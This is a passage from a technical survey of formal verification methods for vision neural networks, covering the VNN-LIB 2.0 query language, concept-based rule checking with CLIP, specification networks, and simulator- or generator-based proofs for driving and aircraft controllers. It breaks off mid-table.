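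  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= Y[1] 0.0))
```

Y[0] is the concept score and Y[1] is the class score. The verifier looks for an x that meets all four conditions. If it reports that the query is unsatisfiable, the rule is proved.

Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input array and one output array. This excluded several kinds of property that matter for rule checking:

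- **Comparisons between two runs of a network**, such as monotonicity and global robustness.
- **Comparisons between networks**, for example before and after retraining.
- **Conditions on hidden layers**, which is where concept models get their inputs.

Engineers got around the limits by merging everything into one larger network. For example, they checked monotonicity by putting two copies of a network side by side. The verifier then examined the merged file instead of the one in use, and it could not transfer bounds between the copies because the query did not identify them as copies.

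Version 1.0 also lacked a formal grammar and a precise meaning. Developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted slightly different versions of the language. Cordeiro and colleagues found the same vagueness in ONNX. Its documentation describes convolution in one sentence without a formula, although a proof about a CNN depends on exactly what convolution does.

Matthew Daggitt announced VNN-LIB 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, and the paper *VNN-LIB 2.0* set out its theory in May 2026. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and mark two networks as identical or as having the same structure with different weights. It can also name the values in a hidden layer, so an engineer can write a linear concept model into the query as w · z + b > 0, where z is the layer's activations, without adding an output to the network. The engineer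 can also declare the specification network that Xie and colleagues use for "stop sign" as a separate network.

Each variable also has a number type. If the engineer writes "float32", the query refers to 32-bit arithmetic with rounding. An engineer who writes "real", as in the example, lets the verifier use exact real numbers and accepts that the result may not hold for the running program. The new version does not make such a verifier sound, but it shows the assumption in the query.

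VNN-LIB's designers give it a precise meaning that doesn't depend on ONNX's informal documentation. They list what any network format must define, such as its number types and the function each network computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They checked the definitions for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. ONNX's operations still need an exact definition, and a working group has been preparing one for a subset of them since 2024.

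VNN-LIB still has no way to express "for every" or "there is" inside a condition. To express the rule about heads and limbs, the engineer, or a program that generates the query, has to list the pixel positions and join the conditions with "and" and "or".

In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0, including one that tests monotonicity on ACAS Xu networks. The three highest-ranked tools in the extended track were again α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT. A more expressive language does not make the proofs easier. A query about two runs of a network doubles the number of ReLUs the verifier must handle. Starting the proof at a hidden layer and verifying only the head can reduce that number.

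## Proving rules over a network's internal representation

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use this shortcut to check rules about concepts. They verify only the head, not the encoder, and in their experiment the head is a single linear layer with no ReLUs. Each query then takes seconds, whereas the full network is far too large to verify for a scope such as "all pictures of trucks". However, the proof covers a set of internal representations, and it is hard to tell which images these correspond to.

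### Rules that compare concepts

Their rule language, Con_spec, has two basic statements about an image:

- predict(c): the network assigns the image to class c.
- con₁ > con₂: concept con₁ is stronger in the image than concept con₂.

"And", "or" and "not" combine these into rules. A typical one is

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

A comparison doesn't need a threshold, as a concept model's yes-or-no answer does. But "wheels > ears" can be true of an image that shows neither. To express that a concept is present, the language defines hasCon(con) as "con is stronger than every other concept on the list".

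Taken literally, this definition can make a rule vacuous. One example in the paper begins "if the image has metallic and has wheels, but does not have ears". The first condition requires metallic > wheels and the second requires wheels > metallic, so no image can meet both. In practice, Mangal and colleagues usually compare a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image. This removes the conflict, but someone has to decide which concepts are irrelevant.

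Whether a rule holds depends on the network, the input scope, and the concept map, the function that measures how strong each concept is.

### Taking concepts from CLIP

The concept map comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with captions. CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training makes the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. The method measures "metallic" as follows.

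1. Put the word into about 70 caption templates, such as "a photo of a metallic object".
2. Run the captions through the text encoder and average the resulting vectors. Call the average q.
3. Take the cosine similarity between q and CLIP's vector for the image as the strength of "metallic".

This requires no images labelled "metallic", whereas supervised concept models need labels for every concept. But step 3 uses CLIP's representation of the image, while the rule is about a different network. Including CLIP's image encoder in the proof would make the problem much larger.

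Mangal and colleagues avoid this by learning an affine map from the classifier's representation to CLIP's:

z = Mw + d

Here w is the classifier's representation e(x) (not the weights of a concept model, as in earlier sections), and z approximates CLIP's vector for the same image. The matrix M and the vector d are chosen to minimize the average squared distance between z and CLIP's actual vector on the training images. Since q · z = (Mᵀq) · w + q · d, each concept again corresponds to a direction in the classifier's representation, Mᵀq. This direction now comes from captions and the map instead of labelled images.

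The map also saves computation when the network is in use. *CAFD* (2026), a paper on detecting faults in vision networks, points out that without the map, CLIP's image encoder would have to process every picture.

### Why checking the head is enough

Let e(B) be the set of representations that the encoder e produces for the images in B. The main theorem states that

the rule holds for the whole network over B exactly when it holds for the head h over e(B).

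The proof has three steps.

1. The predicted class is the class of h(w), and the concept strengths come from Mw + d. Both depend on the image only through w = e(x).
2. Each basic statement therefore has the same truth value for x as for w. The truth of a longer rule depends only on the truth of its parts, so it is also the same for both.
3. As x runs through B, w runs through e(B). If some image breaks the rule, so does its representation. If some representation in e(B) breaks the rule, so does any image in B that produces it.

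The theorem involves no approximation and holds wherever we split the network. But nobody can write down e(B) for "all pictures of trucks", so the verifier has to use a simpler set instead. If that set contains all of e(B), a proof over it covers every image in B, although a counterexample may not correspond to any image. If the set misses part of e(B), the proof doesn't cover the images that map to the missing part.

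### The linear constraints

The simpler set is a box, which limits each number in w to a range. To check the truck rule, a solver looks for a w that satisfies all of these conditions:

1. lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i, so w is in the box.
2. A_truck · w + b_truck ≥ A_k · w + b_k for every other class k, so the head predicts "truck".
3. z = Mw + d.
4. z · q_ears / ‖q_ears‖ ≥ z · q_wheels / ‖q_wheels‖, so the rule is false.

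A and b are the weights of the head. Cosine similarity also divides by ‖z‖, which is not linear in w, but the same factor appears on both sides of condition 4 and cancels, so all the conditions are linear. If no w satisfies them all, the rule holds throughout the box.

The solver also finds the largest possible gap ε between the two sides of condition 4, which indicates how badly the rule can fail. Because ‖z‖ has cancelled, ε is the difference in cosine similarity multiplied by the length of z. A large ε can therefore come from a long z as well as from a large difference in cosine similarity in favor of "ears".

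Suppose w has only two numbers, w₁ and w₂, each between 0.2 and 1. The head predicts "truck" when w₁ ≥ w₂, and the strength of "wheels" is w₁.

- If the strength of "ears" is 0.5·w₂, the rule holds. Whenever the prediction is "truck", w₁ is at least w₂ and so exceeds 0.5·w₂. The smallest lead for "wheels" is 0.1, at (0.2, 0.2).
- If the strength of "ears" is 1.5·w₂, the rule fails. The solver maximises 1.5·w₂ − w₁. The condition for "truck" keeps w₁ from falling below w₂, so the best choice is w₁ = w₂, which gives 0.5·w₂. The worst violation is 0.5, at (1, 1).

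In the second case, the rule still holds in part of the box. If we limit w₁ to [0.8, 1] and w₂ to [0.2, 0.5], "ears" is at most 0.75 and "wheels" is at least 0.8. A rule that fails over the whole box can therefore be proved over a smaller one without changing the network.

### The experiment on RIVAL10

RIVAL10 contains about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as wheels, ears and wet. Mangal and colleagues checked ResNet18, a CNN whose encoder outputs 512 numbers. The network classifies 96.7% of the test images correctly.

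An attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall) and 12 irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons of the form "relevant > irrelevant". The ten classes together give 522 comparisons. The affine map had an R² of 0.786 on the test images, so it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

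Before attempting any proof, they measured how often each comparison held on test images of its class. For trucks the rates were mostly high, except for comparisons involving "text". They then tried to prove only the comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images. They built the boxes in three ways, taking the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers over a set of images:

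| Scope | Images that define the box | Number of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | All images that the network assigns to the class | One per class |
| A₂ | Only those that it assigns correctly | One per class |
| A₃ | Groups of images with similar activation patterns | 11 for truck, 10 for car |

The solver took no more than a few seconds per rule. Violations were smaller in A₂ than in A₁ for every rule, and generally smaller still in A₃. Mangal and colleagues say this is expected, because a network should follow more of the rules on images it classifies correctly. But the ordering is weak evidence about the network, because the A₂ box lies inside the A₁ box, so its worst violation cannot be larger.

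Three of the A₃ boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, had no rule violations. Each contained a single input, so the proof amounted to evaluating the rules on one photograph. The other boxes satisfied some rules and violated others. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and they compare their results to local robustness proofs.

They also applied the method to CLIP itself, used as a classifier. Each box extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations on either side of the class average. The solver found a counterexample in every case, and the violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest.

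These boxes may describe the class poorly. If the 512 numbers were independent and normally distributed, even the largest box would contain about one truck picture in 20 billion, because a picture has to fall within the box's range on all 512 at once. The numbers in real representations are correlated, so the true share is probably higher. Still, a box can exclude most pictures of trucks while including many points that no picture produces.

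### Points that no image produces

Boxes built from the lowest and highest values contain all the images used to build them, but they also contain points that no real image produces. In the earlier small case, the strength of "ears" is 1.5·w₂. Suppose real images produce only the points on the line from (0.5, 0.2) to (1, 0.5). "Wheels" is stronger than "ears" at all these points, so every image obeys the rule. However, the smallest box around the line also contains (0.5, 0.5), where the head predicts "truck" but "ears" is stronger, at 0.75 against 0.5 for "wheels". The solver therefore reports a violation that no image can cause.

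The problem is much worse with 512 numbers. A linear program always has a worst point at a corner of its region, which here is the box cut by the nine conditions that make the predicted class win. At a corner, at least 503 of the 512 numbers equal their lowest or highest value across all the images. A photograph is very unlikely to produce such a combination.

Mangal and colleagues often found that violations were due to noise in the scope, but some may be real. The 95% filter accepts a rule even if up to 5% of the training images of trucks (about 100) break it. If the network classifies even one of those images as a truck, the A₁ and A₂ boxes contain a counterexample and the rule can't be proved. An engineer can look for such cases by checking the rule on the training images before calling the solver.

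A proof over a box also does not cover a new photograph if any of its 512 numbers falls outside the range set for that number. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that describing the representations of realistic images is an open problem, and suggest checking the rules while the network is in use.

### How far to trust CLIP's concepts

Even a proof over exactly the right set would apply only to the directions labeled "wheels" and "ears" in the concept map. Dankworth and colleagues object that CLIP's concepts can be ambiguous and imprecise when two terms describe things that look alike, such as "circle" and "octagon". This matters for traffic signs, where the difference between those shapes can determine the class.

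Mangal and colleagues accept that their proofs are sound only relative to the concept map. They rely on statistical validation to show that the map matches human understanding, and would not attempt a proof for a concept that CLIP represents poorly. This is a reasonable safeguard for concepts such as "metallic". But many of the 522 comparisons are between very different concepts, like wheels and wings, so good results on them provide little evidence that CLIP can tell a circle from an octagon. Another problem is that removing low-scoring comparisons also discards cases where the classifier has not learned the distinction.

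CLIP's image vectors and text vectors also lie in separate regions of their shared space. This offset can bias the comparison towards one concept over another, regardless of what the image shows. A later paper from some of the same researchers, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, reduces the problem by centring the image vectors and the concept vectors before comparing them.

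The affine map is another source of error. In one example, ResNet18 classified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the plane correctly when it processed the picture directly, but classified it as a ship when it received ResNet18's representation through the map. Mangal and colleagues treat this as evidence that the map does not align the two representations faithfully. In a follow-up on the same network, Hu and colleagues assume that the map is good and interpret the same pattern as an error in ResNet18's encoder. On that basis, they attribute 61 of 145 mistakes to the encoder and 84 to the head.

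To test this method, Hu and colleagues damaged the network by randomising some of its weights. When they damaged the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the head, so both results were as expected. But when they damaged only the third of the encoder's four blocks, it attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head. The method therefore cannot reliably show whether a mismatch comes from the encoder, the head or the map.

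A more basic weakness is that the prediction and the concept strengths come from the same representation, so one error in the encoder can corrupt both. Hu and colleagues used PGD to change every test image by up to 8/255 per pixel value, after which ResNet18 misclassified all of them. In the images it misclassified as trucks, most of the concept comparisons expected for trucks held. The attack had evidently made the encoder represent a picture of a cat, for example, as a truck with wheels. Proving that "wheels" is stronger than "ears" whenever the network predicts "truck" does not rule out this kind of failure.

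### Verifying the last layers of a driving network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had earlier verified only the last layers of a network developed by Audi. The network takes a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for a car to follow. One rule was

the road bends strongly to the right → the network does not suggest steering far to the left

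The right-hand side of the rule is a linear condition on the outputs. For the left-hand side, people label images, and a small network learns to predict the labels from the activations of a layer near the output. This "input property characterizer" is a concept model, though it need not be linear. A solver then looks for activations at that layer for which the concept model predicts a right bend and the output is far to the left. The remaining layers contain ReLUs, so the solver has to split the problem into cases.

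Cheng and colleagues considered several scopes. Allowing any activations is safe but too broad for a useful proof. Bounds calculated from all possible pixel values are tighter but still allow unrealistic images. The researchers therefore built the scope from the activations of the training images and added a monitor. If the activations for a new image fall outside the scope, the monitor warns that the proof does not apply.

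The monitor handles new images that the proof doesn't cover, but it doesn't exclude artificial points inside the box. To exclude some of those, Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the small example, w₁ − w₂ ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 along the line of real images. If we add the condition w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0.3, the lead of "ears" over "wheels" is at most 0.5·w₂ − 0.3. Since w₂ is at most 0.5, the lead is at most −0.05, which proves the rule. The monitor must also check these differences, which takes little computation.

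They used this approach to prove that the Audi network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, as long as the assumptions hold. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on such a road, and they suspect the network itself is the reason. The data came from one section of the A9 motorway in Germany.

For some properties, they could not train a usable concept model. When they tried to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes from the late layers, accuracy was little better than chance. They attribute this to late layers discarding information the network does not need for its output. This limits any method that verifies only the head, because the layers that are easiest to verify may no longer represent the concept in the rule. Dankworth and colleagues raise a similar objection to the CLIP-based method, since simple visual concepts may appear mainly in earlier layers.

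The proof also doesn't cover right bends that the concept model misses. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and the concept model fails to report it. Cheng and colleagues claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaves safely on the training images that the concept model misses. This figure can mislead when bends are rare. If 2% of images show a strong right bend and the concept model misses half of them, γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, even though the proof covers only half of the bends.

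### Rules inferred from activations

An engineer can also start from an output and search for conditions on the activations that guarantee it. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that does this with a decision tree, much as ERIC does. Its conditions apply to single neurons instead of whole filters, as in "if neuron 4 is above 0.7 and neuron 2 is at most 5.0, the output is 5". The tool then uses Marabou to try to prove that the rule holds for the network itself.

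Mangal and colleagues used an earlier version of this method to form the groups of images for A₃.

On a small CNN for handwritten digits, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that covered 78% of the fives in the test data. However, the rule uses a layer with ten neurons, apparently one for each digit, so it may be little more than a condition on the class scores. A rule for the digit 2, from an earlier layer with 32 neurons, was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and timed out on the other three.

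The scope of these proofs is again a box around the training images that match the rule. If a proof fails, the tool shrinks the scope, first to the activations of one image and finally to that image alone. The check is certain to succeed on a single image, but such a proof has as little value as one over the smallest A₃ boxes.

Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules for when CLIP correctly tells cars from trucks, using 400 images that it classified correctly and 97 that it misclassified. They did not try to prove these rules, but they consider them promising. One rule for correct answers had a precision of 100% on the training images and 67% on the test images. The reported recall figures imply that the rule held for 69 of the 100 test images that CLIP classified correctly and 34 of the 49 that it misclassified. That is 69% of each group, so the rule gave no information about whether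 CLIP was right.

These rules refer to neurons, so an engineer cannot directly check a rule about heads and limbs against them. The neuron rules are more useful as intermediate steps in a proof. If σ is a condition on the activations of a middle layer, an engineer can prove "if A then B" by proving "if A then σ" on the early layers and "if σ then B" on the later ones. Each proof involves a smaller network.

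### Networks that decide through explicit rules

An ordinary CNN's decision need not depend on the concepts in a rule. A concept bottleneck model has one part that predicts concepts from the image and another that predicts the class from those concepts. If the second part is a set of logical rules, an engineer can verify it with standard tools for logic. The model has to be trained with this structure from the start, so the approach cannot check a detector that is already in use.

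Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*. During training, the model learns a "rulebook", a list of rules in which each concept must be present, must be absent or is irrelevant. For each image, a neural network selects one rule, and the model outputs "yes" if the predicted concepts satisfy that rule.

Suppose the rulebook for "stop sign" has two rules, "octagonal" and "octagonal and not blue". Let s₁ and s₂ stand for the selection of each rule, with exactly one of them true. The decision is then

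stop sign ↔ (s₁ ∧ octagonal) ∨ (s₂ ∧ octagonal ∧ ¬blue)

A model checker is a program that tests whether a property holds in every case a formula allows. Here, two possible selections and four combinations of the two concepts give eight cases to test.

- "If stop sign, then octagonal" holds in all eight, whichever rule the neural network selects.
- "If stop sign, then not blue" fails when the network selects the first rule for a blue octagon.
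- "If octagonal, then stop sign" fails when the network selects the second rule for a blue octagon.

The checker treats the network's selection of a rule as unpredictable, which makes some kinds of rule much easier to prove than others. A necessary condition such as "octagonal" holds if it appears in every rule that can be satisfied. A sufficient condition has to satisfy every rule in the rulebook, because the network might select any of them. In one experiment, the task is to add two handwritten digits. The rulebook for a sum of eight has separate rules for 4 + 4 and 3 + 5, so the checker cannot prove that two fours always give eight.

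Debot and colleagues verified that the digit model never requires one image to show two different digits. On photographs of celebrities, they verified that the model never predicts both baldness and wavy hair for the same person. Using explicit rules lowered accuracy only slightly on the face data, to 63.2%, compared with 65.3% for an ordinary neural network.

One reason for the high accuracy is that the neural network can bypass the concepts. Debot and colleagues prove that it needs only three rules to do so: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present and one that requires every concept to be absent. To answer "yes", the network selects the first rule. To answer "no", it selects whichever of the other two is false for the image. To discourage this, training includes a term that favours rules resembling the typical concepts of the class. The model checker would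 also detect the bypass, because an always-true rule in the rulebook would make "if stop sign, then octagonal" fail.

As with the other methods in this section, the proof starts from internal values instead of the image. If the first part of the model detects an octagon when the image shows a triangle, the decision can satisfy every verified property and still be wrong. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extends the explicit rules to the concepts, so the model can derive "danger ahead" from "pedestrian present". A neural network still predicts the first concepts in each chain directly, without rules that an engineer could inspect.

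## Describing the input with a second network or a simulator

To prove a rule about stop signs for a whole network, including its encoder, an engineer has to specify for the verifier which images show a stop sign, and nobody can write that as a formula over pixels. Xie and colleagues instead use a second trained network that recognises stop signs. Other researchers use a simulator or a generative network to produce images from scene descriptions, such as "stop sign, 10 metres ahead". They know the right answer from the description, so they don't have to recognise the sign in the image.

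### Two networks in one formula

Let f be the network that drives the car and g the specification network, which answers "yes" or "no". The braking rule becomes

for every image x, g(x) = yes → f(x) = decelerate

Both sides now refer to network outputs, which a verifier can handle. Xie and colleagues translate the rule in four steps.

1. Give each neuron two variables, Y for the weighted sum of its inputs and X for its output. For a ReLU, require that X = 0 if Y ≤ 0 and X = Y if Y > 0.
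2. Join the conditions for all neurons of f with "and". The result, φ_f, is true exactly when the variables hold the values that f computes. Build φ_g for the specification network in the same way.
3. Require both networks to receive the same image.
4. Add the negation of the rule.

The complete formula describes a counterexample:

x_f = x_g ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g ∧ (output of g = yes) ∧ (output of f ≠ decelerate)

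The rule holds exactly when this formula has no solution. If a solver finds a solution, the values of the input variables form an image that breaks the rule. The theorem in the paper misprints this condition by requiring the negated formula to be satisfiable instead of unsatisfiable.

Suppose an image is a single number x, the amount of red in it. If g outputs "yes" when x > 0.6 and f outputs "brake" when x > 0.5, a counterexample would be an x above 0.6 and at most 0.5. No such number exists, so the rule holds.

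For the solver, g only adds more neurons. Xie and colleagues could therefore build their tool on Marabou without substantial changes to its core.

### What the tool proved

The experiments covered three properties on handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). For the signs, they used ten of the 43 classes and shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels. The networks were fully connected, not convolutional, and the largest pair had only 210 hidden neurons in total. Each data set gave 220 tasks, and repeating these five times with different networks brought the total across both data sets to 2,200.

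| Property | Tasks per data set | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class agreement: if g recognises class c, f answers c | 10 | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved for all networks |
| Confidence: if an image resembles the training data and f answers c, f is confident | 200 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| Equality: the outputs of f and g differ by at most ε | 10 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

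Nothing in the training encouraged the networks to have these properties, so the many failures are unsurprising. The successful proofs for traffic signs are harder to explain. Xie and colleagues believe the low resolution is the reason, but vacuous satisfaction is more likely.

The first layer of f reduces the 256 pixels to 12 weighted sums, and everything f computes afterwards depends only on those sums. Similarly, g depends only on five weighted sums. Unless the weights of one sum are an exact linear combination of the weights of the others, the 17 sums can take any combination of values. So if g outputs "yes" for one input and f does not output c for another, some third input gives g the same five sums as the first input and f the same 12 sums as the second. On this third input, g outputs "yes" and f does not output c, which breaks the rule. The rule can therefore hold for every input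 only if g never outputs "yes" or f always outputs c.

As printed, the property sets no limits on the pixel values. If the tool restricted them to the valid brightness range, the third input might fall outside it, and the argument would be inconclusive. The paper does not report how often g output "yes" or how accurate any of the networks were. An engineer can settle the question by using the verifier to search for any input on which g outputs "yes".

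The same reasoning predicts the failures of the equality property and the counterexamples for digits, where the two networks together compute 20 sums of 784 pixels. These results show that the tool works, but they show little about how well the networks had learned their task.

### Limiting the scope with an autoencoder

Such counterexamples usually look like static. To exclude static, Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on digits should reconstruct digits well and other images badly. If a is the autoencoder and P the property of interest, the restricted rule is

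for every x, d(x, a(x)) ≤ ε → P(x, f(x))

Here d is the largest difference at any single pixel. The autoencoder thus serves as a formula for the scope B, "images that resemble the training data". *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) describes two tools that use the same idea to discard unrealistic test images.

Xie and colleagues applied the restriction to the confidence property, with ten values of ε from 0.05 to 0.14 and 20 confidence thresholds. The formula for this property requires only that f's confidence be high whenever it outputs c. They describe the property as correct classification with high confidence, but a wrong classification with high confidence also satisfies the formula because it doesn't include the correct label.

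They then removed the autoencoder and checked the digit networks again with ordinary Marabou. The counterexamples were often random noise, and none that they found looked close to a real digit. The two counterexamples they show from the version restricted by the autoencoder look much more like digits. A developer can learn more from those, but two selected pictures are not enough to tell how often the restriction helps.

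The restriction can wrongly admit or exclude inputs. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs far from its training data. Suppose every training example is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 1, such as (0.4, 0.4). An autoencoder can store their sum, 0.8, and output half of it for each number. It then also perfectly reconstructs (100, 100), which is far from the training data. Allowing only valid pixel values limits this kind of extrapolation, but Bouman and Heskes also found good reconstructions of inputs that lie between two classes. A verifier searches the whole scope, so it will find such inputs if they break the rule.

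The scope can also leave out real images. The autoencoder for digits compresses 196 pixels into ten neurons, and the condition requires it to reconstruct every pixel to within 0.14. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one slightly misplaced stroke in the reconstruction is enough to exclude a real digit. Many real digits probably fall outside the scope, so a proof would not cover them. Counting the held-out images that meet the condition would show how many are excluded, but Xie and colleagues do not report that number.

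### Agreement and shared mistakes

A proof of the braking rule shows that f brakes whenever g outputs "yes", but not that g is right. In the example with one number, suppose that real stop signs start at x = 0.4. At x = 0.45, g does not output "yes" and f does not brake, yet the proof is still valid. A counterexample can come from an error in either network. For example, g may have classified an advertisement as a stop sign when f was correct not to brake.

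Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to share errors. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference networks.

Different training helps less than one might hope. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers with increasingly different data, architectures and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. If two networks each miss 1% of stop signs with that correlation, they both miss

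0.01² + 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.6%

of them, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. So on 60% of the signs that f misses, g would miss the sign as well, and no counterexample would appear. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Data from different sensors reduced the correlation more efficiently.

These experiments used small academic data sets, but recent work on other tasks has found the same pattern. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 vision-language models and found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from different families. Voting together, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent ones. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), ten kinds of classifier were tested on images that record many wavelengths per pixel. In one test, all ten failed on the same 1,779 pixels,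 nearly all from two classes. Separately written software has this problem too, because some inputs are hard for people and models alike. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict.

Reference networks are the stronger part of the reply, and their advantage does not depend on the two networks making independent errors. If the rule holds, f can miss a stop sign only where g also misses it, so f's miss rate cannot exceed g's. A certifier could test one reference network on millions of labelled photographs and find that it misses 0.1% of stop signs. Any manufacturer's network that passed the proof would then miss at most 0.1% of stop signs in that kind of photograph, and the test would not need to be repeated.

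To pass under this plan, f must also brake at everything that g mistakes for a stop sign, including any patterns of static in the scope. The easiest way for a manufacturer to reproduce these false alarms might be to train f to imitate g. The reference network g also has to be small enough for a verifier to handle, which may make it less accurate than f. The plan could work for a narrow scope and a very good g, but nobody has demonstrated it on a network of realistic size.

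### Putting the simulator into the rule

A simulator reverses the problem. As in the scene-based version of robustness that Seshia and colleagues proposed, s lists the contents of a scene and R(s) is the picture of it. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, propose rules of the form

for every scene s, Φ(s, f(R(s)))

Φ can be the rule "if s contains a stop sign within 30 metres, the output is decelerate". The stop sign is an entry in a list, so the rule needs neither a pixel formula nor a specification network.

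They also split f into a perception part p and a reasoning part r. The perception part has to recover the scene from the picture:

for every s, ‖s − p(R(s))‖ ≤ ε

The reasoning part, r, then uses the recovered list to choose an action. Engineers could prove once that the perception part recovers the list correctly, and recheck only r when a car moves to a country with different traffic rules. They can drop the requirement of correct recovery for irrelevant entries, such as decoration.

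In the paper's tiny example, white pixels on a black background represent obstacles, and the network has to output "change direction" if any obstacle lies in the bottom half of the picture. Girard-Satabin and colleagues report a successful verification in the abstract, but in the text they postpone the results to a later version. The example also avoids the hard part of their proposal, which is turning an entire realistic simulator into a formula for the verifier. An obstacle is a white pixel by definition, so they could describe all possible pictures by requiring every pixel to be 0 or 1. A realistic driving simulator computes light, shadow and texture with a very large program, and they leave its translation to future work.

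### Learning to draw the scene

A neural network trained to imitate the simulator is easier to put into a proof than the simulator itself. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) used one in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* to check another network, which estimates a car's distance from a lane marking.

1. They collected 10,000 pictures from the driving simulator AirSim, each labelled with the distance d and the car's angle θ to the line.
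2. They trained a decoder R to draw the picture from d and θ.
3. They connected the decoder to the distance estimator f. The combined network takes two numbers as input, not 256 pixels.
4. They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.6 degrees, and ran a verifier on every cell.

The requirement for a cell was

for every (d, θ) in the cell, |f(R(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

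The verifier proved it for 218 cells (55%), found a counterexample in 56 (14%) and could not decide 126 (32%). This took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once. Each counterexample is a position and an angle, so a developer can see where the estimator fails without interpreting images. The failures occurred close to the line at negative angles and about 3 metres away from it at positive angles.

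In another experiment, some of the lines had a gap of varying width. The distance and angle do not determine the gap, so the decoder received a third input, z, whose meaning it learned from the pictures. With a looser tolerance of 0.5 metres and a revised estimator, the verifier proved the property for 37% of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 36%.

Serrano and colleagues call their results correct "modulo the decoder". If the decoder draws the line in the wrong place, the verifier will check the estimator against the wrong distance. Both networks were also trained on the same 10,000 pictures, so if those pictures don't include a wet road or a second line, neither network has learned to handle it and the proof doesn't cover it.

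In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) extended the idea from single estimates to a moving vehicle. A network steers a taxiing aircraft using pictures from a camera on the wing. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to imitate the camera. In a GAN, a generator produces pictures and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from the training pictures. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated which steering angles the network could output in each, which let them trace every possible path from cell to cell.

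They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. Both results apply only to images that the generator can produce.

### The gap between generated and real images

These proofs have two gaps, one between the generator and the simulator and one between the simulator and a real camera. Researchers have mostly measured the first. Serrano and colleagues report an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.823 between the decoder's pictures and AirSim's, where 1 means identical, for black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. An average is the wrong measure for a proof, because the estimator may fail on a single picture that the decoder cannot produce.

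Katz and colleagues used a more suitable measure. For each training picture, they used a verifier to find the closest picture that the generator can draw for the same position and heading. The distances showed that one version of their generator had collapsed to a narrow range of pictures and omitted large parts of the centre line's dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out much of the runway.

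Distances of this kind could also support a stronger proof. Let z stand for the generator's other inputs, and suppose that every real picture of scene s is within a distance r of some picture R(s, z). An engineer could then try to prove

for every s, every z and every x with ‖x − R(s, z)‖ ≤ r, Φ(s, f(x))

Katz and colleagues suggest combining the scene description with local robustness as future work, which would cover the real pictures as well. This becomes harder as r grows, and the value of r has to come from real photographs. Their own pictures came from the flight simulator X-Plane and show 200 metres of one runway. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they also reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16.

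### Generative models since 2025

Newer generators are smaller and more faithful. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* replaces the GAN's arbitrary inputs with physical quantities that the engineer chooses, so a range of inputs corresponds to a known range of conditions. The test case is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. The table divides the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell in the "unsafe" column contains at least one combination of distance and speed from which the car fails.

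| Image generator | Parameters | SSIM | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
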